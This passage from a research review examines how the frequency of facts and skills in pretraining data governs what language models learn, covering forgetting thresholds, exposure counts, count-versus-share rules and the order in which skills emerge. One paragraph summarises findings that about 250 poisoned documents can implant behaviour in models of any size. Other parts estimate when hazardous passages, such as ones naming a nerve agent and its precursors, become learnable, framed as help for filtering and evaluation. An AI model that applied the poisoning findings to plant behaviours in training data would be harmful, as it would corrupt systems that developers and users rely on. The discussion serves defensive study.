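Gains can build up only if the next exposure comes before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues therefore extended their fitted lines to the point where $R$ reaches zero, and they call the interval at that point the learnability threshold. In their account, a fact that recurs at shorter intervals becomes more probable until the model can produce it, and the model learns the most frequent facts first. If a fact recurs at longer intervals, each gain disappears before the next exposure, so the model never learns it, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. It would also mean that learning a fact depends on how often it recurs, rather than on how many times it appears in total.

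The threshold is sensitive to the decay constant $a$. In a simplified calculation, a line that starts at $R=1$ one step after the peak reaches zero after $10^{1/a}$ steps. That is 10,000 steps (42 billion tokens at OLMo's batch size) if $a=0.25$, but 100,000 steps (420 billion tokens) if $a=0.20$. The paper's own estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the test.

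The same formula suggests that staying within the threshold may not be enough. Suppose each exposure adds one unit of log probability, and the whole accumulated gain then fades with $a=0.25$ until the next exposure. If a quarter of the gain survives each gap, the successive peaks are 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, and never exceed 1.33.

| Steps between exposures | Share of the gain left at the next exposure | Level that the peaks approach |
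|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 4 units |
| 100 | 50% | 2 units |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1.33 units |
| 10,000 | none | 1 unit |

On these assumptions, a fact that appears every 1,000 steps is well within the threshold, but its probability rises little more after a thousand exposures than after three. Whether the model ever produces the fact would depend on whether that limited rise is enough. We can't tell from the experiment, because Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities and did not test what the model would write.

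They did not observe the threshold directly either. They tracked forgetting for about 6 billion tokens, and their lowest estimate of the threshold for the larger model is more than ten times that. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure raised the log probability more, but the estimated thresholds dropped to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. The account of gains that build up and fade is well supported over the period they measured, but the thresholds are rough extrapolations.

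### Exposure counts from controlled experiments

Other researchers have trained models from scratch and varied the number of exposures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The frequently cited figure of 1,000 exposures comes from this work, but it does not measure how many exposures a model needs to learn one fact.

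Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times could store about 1. One person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or 2.1 million after 100, ignoring the space that the names take up. A model therefore needs roughly 1,000 exposures per fact to reach its full capacity, and 100 to reach half of it. A model with spare capacity may learn a particular fact from fewer exposures.

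The model's architecture affected how much it stored only when it saw each fact relatively few times. At 1,000 exposures, all the architectures tested stored about the same amount. At 100, models built like LLaMA or Mistral stored about 1.3 times less than those built like GPT-2, even with the best learning rates found.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) studied learning at different exposure counts more directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained 360-million-parameter models on about 7 billion tokens of web text mixed with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents in the style of blog posts, adverts and forum replies. The researchers then tested the trained models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

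In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96%, climbing quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelling off at around 1,000. Before that, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 20 to 40 raised accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Multiple-choice questions are fairly lenient, since the model only has to rank the right answer above three wrong ones. It would probably need more exposures to give the answer without seeing the options.

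Seeing a fact in one language also did very little to help a model answer questions about it in another. In a model trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language helped about 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was still only 5.9%.

To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens. Knowledge did not measurably transfer between them, so separate tokens alone can block transfer. If a fact appears 500 times in English and 500 times in Arabic, the count to use when predicting whether the model can answer in English is therefore much closer to 500 than to 1,000.

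### Facts in ordinary training text

In 2023, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal and colleagues drew wide attention to the link between frequency in training data and factual knowledge. They compared models' answers to factual questions with the number of training documents that mentioned the people, places and things involved. Gaber and colleagues point out that studies of natural text, such as this one, report much slower learning than controlled experiments do.

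One likely reason is that the counts are too high. Most passages about Australia don't say that Canberra is its capital, so counting every appearance of "Australia" greatly overstates how often a model sees that fact. If only one mention in ten states the fact, a model that needs 300 exposures will seem to need 3,000. Counting only passages that name both the country and its capital is better, but it still overcounts. A sentence about a flight from Paris to the south of France contains both names without saying that Paris is the capital.

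Gottesman and colleagues tested several of these counts on a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained on their labelled copy of Wikipedia. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted the model's accuracy best. It did better than counting passages with either one alone, and better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which researchers often use to measure popularity.

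*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of joint count on a much larger scale. It tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in the model's training corpus that contained both the subject and the answer. After training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the share of facts the model recalled correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of this count. The correlation was weak at 41 billion tokens but strong by about 125 billion.

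This correlation describes facts grouped by frequency, and predicting whether a model knows a particular fact is harder. Liu and colleagues looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate.

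The best cutoffs also varied between languages, from 12 documents for Spanish and 19 for French to 3,485 for Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute the low figures to transfer from English, which shares an alphabet and many names with Spanish and French. This fits the finding that separate tokens block transfer. Because the cutoffs vary so much, developers can't apply the figure of 108 documents to other kinds of text.

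Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, looked for a gradual relationship instead of a cutoff. They trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia, and counted the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 79% to 89% of the time for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time for the rest. They modelled the chance of a correct answer as

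$$P(\text{correct})=1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}},$$

where $x$ is the number of sentences and $\alpha$ measures how efficiently the model learns. For their best model, $\alpha$ was 0.12, which gives a 12% chance with no sentences, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. There is no point on this curve at which a fact suddenly becomes known. The curve is too pessimistic about common facts, though, since the same model answered 85% of the questions in the high-frequency group correctly.

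The two Wikipedia studies' results partly conflict on which facts larger models do better on. In Christoph and colleagues' tests, larger models did better on rarer facts, including those that appeared in 128 sentences or fewer, but had no consistent advantage on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts whose terms appeared together in at least 100 passages and made little difference to rarer ones. Their test was harder because the model had to complete a sentence without being given options. Perhaps a larger model learns enough about a rare fact to recognise the answer but not to produce it.

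### Common facts that models forget and rare ones they learn

Gottesman and colleagues also tracked which facts their model learned and forgot between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The model learned more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. But it learned 8% of the facts whose terms appeared together only 1 to 10 times in the interval, and forgot 5.2% of those whose terms appeared together more than 1,000 times.

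The accumulate-and-forget account doesn't easily explain why a model would lose a fact it sees this often. A thousand appearances in 20,000 steps is one every 20 steps on average, far more often than any of the estimated thresholds require. Some of the losses may be noise, since a small change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The joint counts may also include many passages that mention both terms without stating the fact.

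Gottesman and colleagues found that recall may also depend on whether the text uses names or relies on descriptions and pronouns. Among facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions, those the model recalled correctly had a higher proportion of passages that named both the subject and the answer. The difference was smaller for less frequent facts and absent for the rarest. This is only a correlation. Testing whether names improve recall would require replacing the pronouns with names and training the model again.

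The timing of learning also varied with the type of fact. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but the most about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Predictions based on frequency alone would miss such differences.

### Does the wording have to vary?

In the paraphrasing experiment by Chang and colleagues, varied wording had a modest benefit. Identical repeats raised the log probability more at first, even for reworded test sentences, but those gains usually faded faster than the gains from paraphrases. By the end of the measurements, the gains from the two methods were similar. In one exception, the 1-billion-parameter model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, gains on reworded sentences faded faster after paraphrases (decay constant 0.26) than after identical repeats (0.22). With small batches, there was little difference.

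Varied wording matters far more when models are tested with questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the same series, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of these people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had seen.

When each person had only one fixed biography, the models could recite it almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Varying the text solved this problem, but a larger model and up to 1,350 passes over the same text did not.

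| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

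Allen-Zhu and Li used a nearly linear probe to find out what had gone wrong. When each person had one fixed biography, the probe identified the employer from the model's activations with only 2% accuracy until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those cues. When the wording and order varied, the name was the only consistent cue. The probe could then identify all six details almost perfectly from activations near the start of the biography, before the text had mentioned any of them.

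Varying the wording of facts hardly changes how much a model stores. In their later paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on one fixed biography per person still stored about 2 bits per parameter, although they could use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions. Researchers who want to study knowledge rather than recitation therefore vary the wording in their training data, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) does with a similar set of biographies.

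Paraphrases keep the fact the same and change everything around it, which teaches the model to connect the name directly to the answer. This kind of variety differs from contextual diversity, which is the range of words found near a given word. The work on contextual diversity in models also used a different test, surprisal, which would have missed the problem with the fixed biographies because the models predicted their text almost perfectly.

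The same gap could mislead anyone who tests a model for dangerous knowledge. If a synthesis method appears in the training data as many copies of one document, the model may fail every direct question about it and still write out the whole method when given its first line. Developers could predict little about either result from the number of copies alone. They would also need to count the different wordings, and to test whether the model can recite the method as well as answer questions about it.

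Even a count of wordings wouldn't be completely reliable, because models can learn how to retrieve facts from text about other things. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, called celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with a single biography. When they mixed questions about half the people into the initial training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Real training data contains many well-known people and many questions with answers, so a model may be able to answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording.

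## Is it the count or the share of the data that matters?

Suppose 1,000 passages in a training corpus name both a nerve agent and one of its precursors. If the corpus has 100 billion tokens, one of these passages appears every 100 million tokens on average. If it has 10 trillion, one appears every 10 billion. Under a count rule, learning depends on the number of exposures, so models trained on either corpus should learn the connection equally well. Under a share rule, learning depends on the fraction of the training text that these passages make up, so the model trained on the smaller corpus should learn the connection better, because that fraction is a hundred times larger.

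Which rule is right matters most for rare hazards. Developers can enlarge a corpus by adding more text of the same kinds, which raises the number of dangerous passages but leaves their share about the same. If the count rule is right, a model trained on enough of this text will learn any hazard that keeps appearing in it, and rarity only delays the learning. If the share rule is right and there is a minimum share, the model will never learn a hazard below that minimum, however long it trains. A filter would have to limit the number of dangerous passages under the count rule, and their share of the corpus under the share rule.

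### Evidence for the count

Merullo and colleagues looked for the point at which a model begins to represent a factual relation in a simple, linear form. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns its activations for "Miles Davis", $\mathbf{s}$, into the activations from which it predicts "trumpet", $\mathbf{o}$. This calculation runs through many layers, but for some relations a single linear map approximates it well:

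$$\mathbf{o}\approx W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

The same $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ apply to every musician, so the map that takes Miles Davis to the trumpet should also take Cat Stevens to the guitar. Researchers call such a map a linear relational embedding. To find $W$, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of a relation, calculated how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ would change $\mathbf{o}$, and averaged the results.

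They then used the map in reverse to choose edits like the one that switches Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar. A relation's causality score is the proportion of these edits that work. The researchers preferred this score to checking whether the map and the model give the same answer, because an early checkpoint that always outputs one common word would do well on that test.

They scored 24 relations, such as countries' largest cities and companies' headquarters, at eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. They also scored the finished version of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, and more weakly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9, which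 they consider nearly perfect, once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B.

At any one checkpoint, these thresholds can't show whether the count or the share matters, because a relation with twice the count also has twice the share. Comparing checkpoints helps distinguish them. A relation with 1,000 co-occurrences by 41 billion tokens has one every 41 million tokens, while a relation that reaches 1,000 only at 2 trillion tokens has one every 2 billion. Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold very probably had good linear representations at either checkpoint, although these shares differ about fiftyfold. GPT-J also suggests that the count matters more. Its training corpus, the Pile, is about a sixth the size of OLMo-7B's, so the two models' thresholds differ about twelvefold as shares but only twofold as counts.

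This is still a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues couldn't feasibly retrain the models with altered data, and they had only three models to compare. A model can also know facts that appear less often than their threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the relation's causality score in OLMo-7B was 44%. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples in the prompt. So few mentions should be too few under either rule. Perhaps the search missed some, such as those that spelled "Boötes" without the two dots.

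Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate a term's frequency in the training data from the language model alone. It used the linear-map scores and the probabilities of correct answers, and they tested it on relations it hadn't seen. For the objects of a relation, such as "trumpet", the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. An estimator trained on OLMo-7B was that close 65% of the time on GPT-J, compared with 42% when it used only the probabilities.

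Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. Estimates of how often two terms appear together, which would be more useful for hazardous knowledge, were hardly better than guessing the average. To move the estimator between models, the researchers had to scale by the ratio of the models' training tokens, which makes more sense if the representations reflect shares. But the tolerance was a factor of ten, so this is weak evidence for either counts or shares.

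Research on sabotaged training data also supports the count rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) found that 250 malicious documents had similar effects on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the corpus.

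### Evidence for the share

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found cases in which models learned almost nothing from thousands of exposures. The researchers trained models with the Pythia architecture on a mix of educational web pages and invented biographies, much like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Each biography gave five details about a person, in varying order and wording. The researchers checked whether the model could correctly complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

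One experiment varied the mixing ratio, the proportion of training tokens that came from biographies. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model did no better than guessing until the ratio passed about 0.25.

| Mixing ratio | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

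Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed ratio, accuracy was near zero in the smallest models but rose quickly to more than 60% above a critical size. This critical size was larger at lower ratios.

These results alone don't favour the share rule, because a higher ratio also means more exposures when training length is fixed. Gu and colleagues therefore trained some of the failing models for much longer. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so we can work out how often each one appeared.

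| Model size | One appearance every | Total appearances | Details recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 80 million tokens | 400 | 40% |
| 70 million | 160 million tokens | about 3,000 | almost none |
| 410 million | 320 million tokens | 100 | 80% |
| 410 million | 640 million tokens | 200 | almost none |

The number of appearances alone can't explain this. The 70-million-parameter model recalled 40% of the details after 400 appearances of each biography, but almost none after 3,000 appearances spaced twice as far apart. The same sudden changes showed up in the models' surprisal on unseen text, so the strict recall test didn't cause them. Changing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences made little difference, so the frequency that matters seems to be appearances per token rather than per training step.

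The share rule also implies that a model can learn more facts from a dataset if developers discard part of it, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. At a ratio of 0.2, a 410-million-parameter model learned essentially nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only half of the people and repeated them twice as often, the model recalled 37% of the details, measured across all 1.28 million people, including those left out of training. When they kept 62.5% of the people, recall was only about 1%.

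In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared counts and shares more directly. They trained models on web text totalling either 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, with the same number of copies of each, up to 256. On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the inserted texts less well when trained on the larger corpus.

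So the count isn't enough to predict memorisation, even in a fairly large model. The experiment doesn't show that the share is enough either. If it were, five times as many copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect. Wei and colleagues couldn't compare exactly equal shares, because they mostly increased the number of copies in steps of four.

Some reported thresholds don't show whether the count or the share matters. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that a 163-million-parameter model learned to say which of two countries is larger when synthetic examples made up 0.1% of its training data, but not when they made up 0.01%. They call this a critical density. But the training data always totalled 1.1 billion tokens, so the larger share also meant ten times as many examples.

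### Why a model with room for a fact may not learn it

The small models in Gu and colleagues' experiments had enough capacity to store the biographies. The details of 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits, and at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model can store 140 million bits. Gu and colleagues argue that capacity still explains the failure to learn the biographies, because they compete for it with everything else in the training text.

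They compare training to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Training lowers average surprisal, so the value of storing something is how much it lowers that average. Storing one bit of information about a fact lowers surprisal by one bit each time the fact comes up. If the fact makes up a fraction $f$ of the training text, storing that bit lowers average surprisal by $f$ bits per token.

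Web text contains an enormous range of patterns, some much more useful than others. A small model has room only for the most useful ones, so an extra bit of capacity would still save a lot. As models grow, the patterns still to be learned become less and less valuable. If surprisal on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C+AM^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, then one more bit of capacity saves about $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fact is worth storing only if $f$ is greater than this, so the threshold frequency is

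$$f_{\text{threshold}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Suppose a fact comes up once every 100 million tokens, and each bit stored about it saves 1 bit over those tokens. In a small model, a bit used for web patterns might save 3 bits over the same tokens, so the model wouldn't learn the fact. In a model ten times larger, with $\alpha=0.28$, a bit used for web patterns would save only about 0.16 bits, so the fact would be worth storing.

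The formula leaves out the length of training because Gu and colleagues assume an ideal learner that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. For such a learner, only shares matter. The formula also explains why learning was so sudden. All the biographies were equally frequent, so they became worth storing at about the same point. Facts in ordinary text vary widely in frequency, so Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold, with no obvious jump in the model's overall knowledge.

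To test the formula, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies and trained models of several sizes. For each size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, fairly close to the exponent of 1.283 they had predicted from the models' surprisal on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

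Published models roughly follow a similar pattern. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, though the strength of the effect varied between families. Gu and colleagues also used the pattern in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from the questions it could answer. Their 95% range ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters, so the relationship is much too loose for precise predictions about a particular model.

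### Can both rules be right?

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. The threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences describes a whole relation, and every passage about any country's capital can help a model form the linear map for capitals. The biographies have no shared pattern like this, because each person's details are random. In the planted-document experiments, all 250 documents contribute to a single behaviour.

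The apparent threshold depends on the test, even for the same text. Wei and colleagues could detect memorisation of Wikipedia passages after 4 copies when they measured surprisal, but only after 16 when they tested whether the model would reproduce the text. Differences between tests can't fully explain the varying thresholds, however, because they used the same tests for both corpus sizes and still found a difference.

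As Gu and colleagues lowered the mixing ratio from 0.8 to about 0.4, the training needed to reach a given accuracy roughly doubled, so the number of exposures needed stayed about the same, as the count rule predicts. At lower ratios, the required training rose much faster. At 0.25, it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted. The count rule therefore seems to work while a fact's share of the data is comfortably above a threshold set by the model's capacity, and to fail as the share approaches that threshold.

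This change from one rule to the other makes sense if models forget. In the accumulate-and-forget account, an exposure helps only if some of the gain from the last one remains, and a fact's share of the data determines how long the gaps between exposures are. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, varied the gaps while keeping the count and share the same. They trained OLMo models on web text with an artificial task added, either as one example in every batch or in larger groups at longer intervals, up to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer.

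Huang and colleagues also found that larger models kept more of what they had learned between exposures. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the parameter changes the task required and disrupted them, while in a 1-billion-parameter model there was almost no overlap. In a simpler simulation, small models learned a rare task after each exposure but lost it before the next. The researchers' mathematical analysis of that simulation resembles the knapsack argument, in that a rare feature survives only if it is more useful than the least useful common feature it would displace.

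These experiments didn't cover very large models or very long training runs. But they suggest that a threshold share could arise because common text overwrites a rare fact in a small model before the fact appears again, while a larger model retains enough of it for the exposures to add up.

The power law can be used to estimate roughly whether the 1,000 passages about a nerve agent appear often enough for a model to learn from them. The estimates in the table start from the threshold for the 410-million-parameter model, which lay between one appearance every 320 million tokens and one every 640 million, and assume that the measured exponent of 1.152 holds for much larger models.

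| Model size | Estimated threshold: one mention every | 1,000 passages in 100 billion tokens | 1,000 passages in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 to 2 billion tokens | above threshold | below threshold |
| 7 billion | 8 to 17 billion tokens | above threshold | close to threshold |
| 70 billion | 120 to 240 billion tokens | above threshold | above threshold |

By these estimates, a relation with 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B's 2 trillion tokens, or one every 2 billion, is well above the threshold for a model of that size. If so, Merullo and colleagues would have found a rule based on count because every relation that reached 1,000 co-occurrences was frequent enough for exposures to add up.

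The planted-document result may also fit a share rule, because Souly and colleagues increased the amount of data along with the size of the model. By the power law, a model 20 times larger has a threshold share about 30 times lower. With 20 times as much data, it would need only about a third fewer documents. A share rule can therefore produce a nearly constant count when models and datasets grow together. But the power law comes from experiments on facts, and triggered behaviours may follow a different one.

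The thresholds in the table are uncertain. Starting from the 70-million-parameter model instead would roughly double the intervals, and nobody has tested the exponent in controlled experiments on models with tens of billions of parameters. The direction of the effect is better supported, since Gu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues all found that larger models learn or memorise from fewer or rarer exposures. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that tests on small models may be a poor guide to what larger models will learn from the same data. A larger model may still learn a rare hazard even if a small one shows no sign of it after very long training.

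## Does frequency also predict abstract concepts and skills?

Researchers can count words in training data and, with more difficulty, facts. It is much harder to count how often the text requires arithmetic, irony or copying a name. Yet one influential theory holds that this frequency determines when a model learns each skill.

### A theory in which frequency sets the order

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn in separate pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm such as addition, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta improve far more predictions than others, and the paper assumes that models learn the most useful ones first.

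Suppose we rank the quanta from the most used to the least used. The theory assumes that the share of predictions that the $k$-th quantum improves is a power of its rank:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$, so a skill needed a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and a model learns the first quantum in 100 steps, it learns the tenth in about 2,500 steps and the hundredth in about 63,000. When a model makes several passes over a limited dataset, they instead assume that each quantum requires a threshold number of examples.

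This would explain why a model's average surprisal falls smoothly while particular abilities often appear suddenly, because the average combines a huge number of small jumps. It also suggests a way to forecast future skills by estimating how often each would improve predictions of the training text, as Michaud and colleagues propose.

They tested the theory on an artificial problem built to fit its assumptions. A small network received strings of ones and zeros and had to output whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three digits, and some appeared much more often than others. The network learned each version fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly. The versions were about equally difficult, so little besides frequency could affect the order.

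The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Given how surprisal falls as Pythia models get larger, the theory implies that group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test is imprecise.

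The forecast also requires knowing how often a skill appears in the training data, which is hard to measure. As with sycophancy, counting mentions of its name isn't enough, since a page of worked sums provides practice in addition without containing the word "addition".

The theory also treats skills as independent and, in its simplest form, as equally hard to learn, though a pupil who can't subtract won't learn long division, however often it comes up. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may depend on one another, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that all learning is all-or-nothing. For most of the tokens they examined, predictions improved at several model sizes. Either many quanta contribute to each prediction, or learning is more gradual than the theory assumes.

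### Skills emerge in a similar order in different models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, the study that compared absolute and relative thresholds, Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn simple skills before the complex ones built from them. They used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that mostly chain simple ones together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires adding "-ing" and capitalising. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 checkpoints each, and counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%.

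Models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, followed by plurals and verb endings, and then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning last. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders in which they learned these skills had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The lowest was 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model tested and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. With relative thresholds, the average fell to about 0.5, and some pairs correlated below 0.1.

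In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its parts, as expected. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. The test is lenient because ties count as successes, and ties are likely when checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. The three clearest exceptions all involved giving the first letter of a text. The simple version of that task used whole sentences while the composite versions used single words, so the "simple" task may have been harder.

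Liu and colleagues also predicted each composite task's learning curve without using the model's scores on that task. They represented each task by the model's average activation vector over prompts it answered correctly, then estimated the task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy during training, depending on the model, and were wrong by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. The average error rose by about 13 points when they used only the curves of simple tasks, which suggests that knowing when a model learned the simple tasks is not enough to predict when it will combine them.

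A developer could not use this method to forecast a skill before it appears. The vector comes from correct answers, so the model must already do the task correctly at least sometimes. The method also requires the learning curves of other tasks from the same training run.

### Does a shared order come from shared data?

Liu and colleagues did not count how often the training text required each skill, so their results don't show why the order is stable. Frequency alone could explain it if skills have much the same frequency ranking in every large English corpus. These corpora all contain many repeated names and plurals, but comparatively few multi-step calculations. Alternatively, some skills may be easier for these models to learn, so they would come first with almost any data.

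*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* showed that simple statistics explain much of what models predict, whichever corpus they train on. But other factors may also influence skills such as arithmetic, which depend on more than short sequences of words.

Liu and colleagues' study allows a rough test by comparing Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project. Amber's training data is mainly natural language, while Crystal's contains much more code, yet the orders in which they learned the tasks correlated at 0.87. The extra code presumably changes how often a model needs to translate French or manipulate strings, so the orders might have differed more if only frequency mattered. This suggests that difficulty matters too, although without counts we can't tell how much the frequencies of the 91 tasks differed.

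The best way to separate the two explanations is to change the data deliberately, as Chan and colleagues did in their experiments on comparing countries. The correct method emerged at about step 2,500 when synthetic comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, and within the first 1,000 steps when they made up 1%. More examples made the skill emerge earlier, as the quantization hypothesis predicts. However, the synthetic examples used the same wording as the test, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

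It matters which frequency one counts, because in the same experiments frequent practice at the task sped up learning, while large differences in how often the country names appeared slowed it down. Before the model learned to compare sizes, it tended to choose whichever country it had seen more often. At this stage it would choose France over Brazil as the larger country, because France appears about 212 million times in the pretraining text and Brazil only 67 million. It then tended to choose a country by its position in the question, and only after that did it start to use the countries' actual sizes. When Chan and colleagues made all the countries about equally frequent, the early tendency to choose the more frequent country became weaker and the model started using actual sizes sooner.

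Larger countries tend to appear more often, so choosing the more frequent name often gives the right answer. A model can therefore do better than chance on a test well before it has the skill the test is meant to measure. Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained without synthetic examples, although some models skipped stages on some tasks.

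### Predicting when a copying mechanism forms

Researchers understand part of the mechanism behind copying, the first skill in Liu and colleagues' order. A Transformer has many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In a story about a Mr Pemberton, an induction head makes "Pemberton" more likely after the next "Mr".

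Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that would predict when these heads form. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and sequence lengths. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. If a head was copying, then during the second pass it would attend strongly to the token that had come next the first time. The number of training tokens at which such heads emerged closely followed

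$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in a sequence. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values, which included Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect.

The table shows what the formula gives for three training setups, the last of which is Pythia's.

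| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Training tokens when heads form | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 410 million | 780 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 820 million | 390 |

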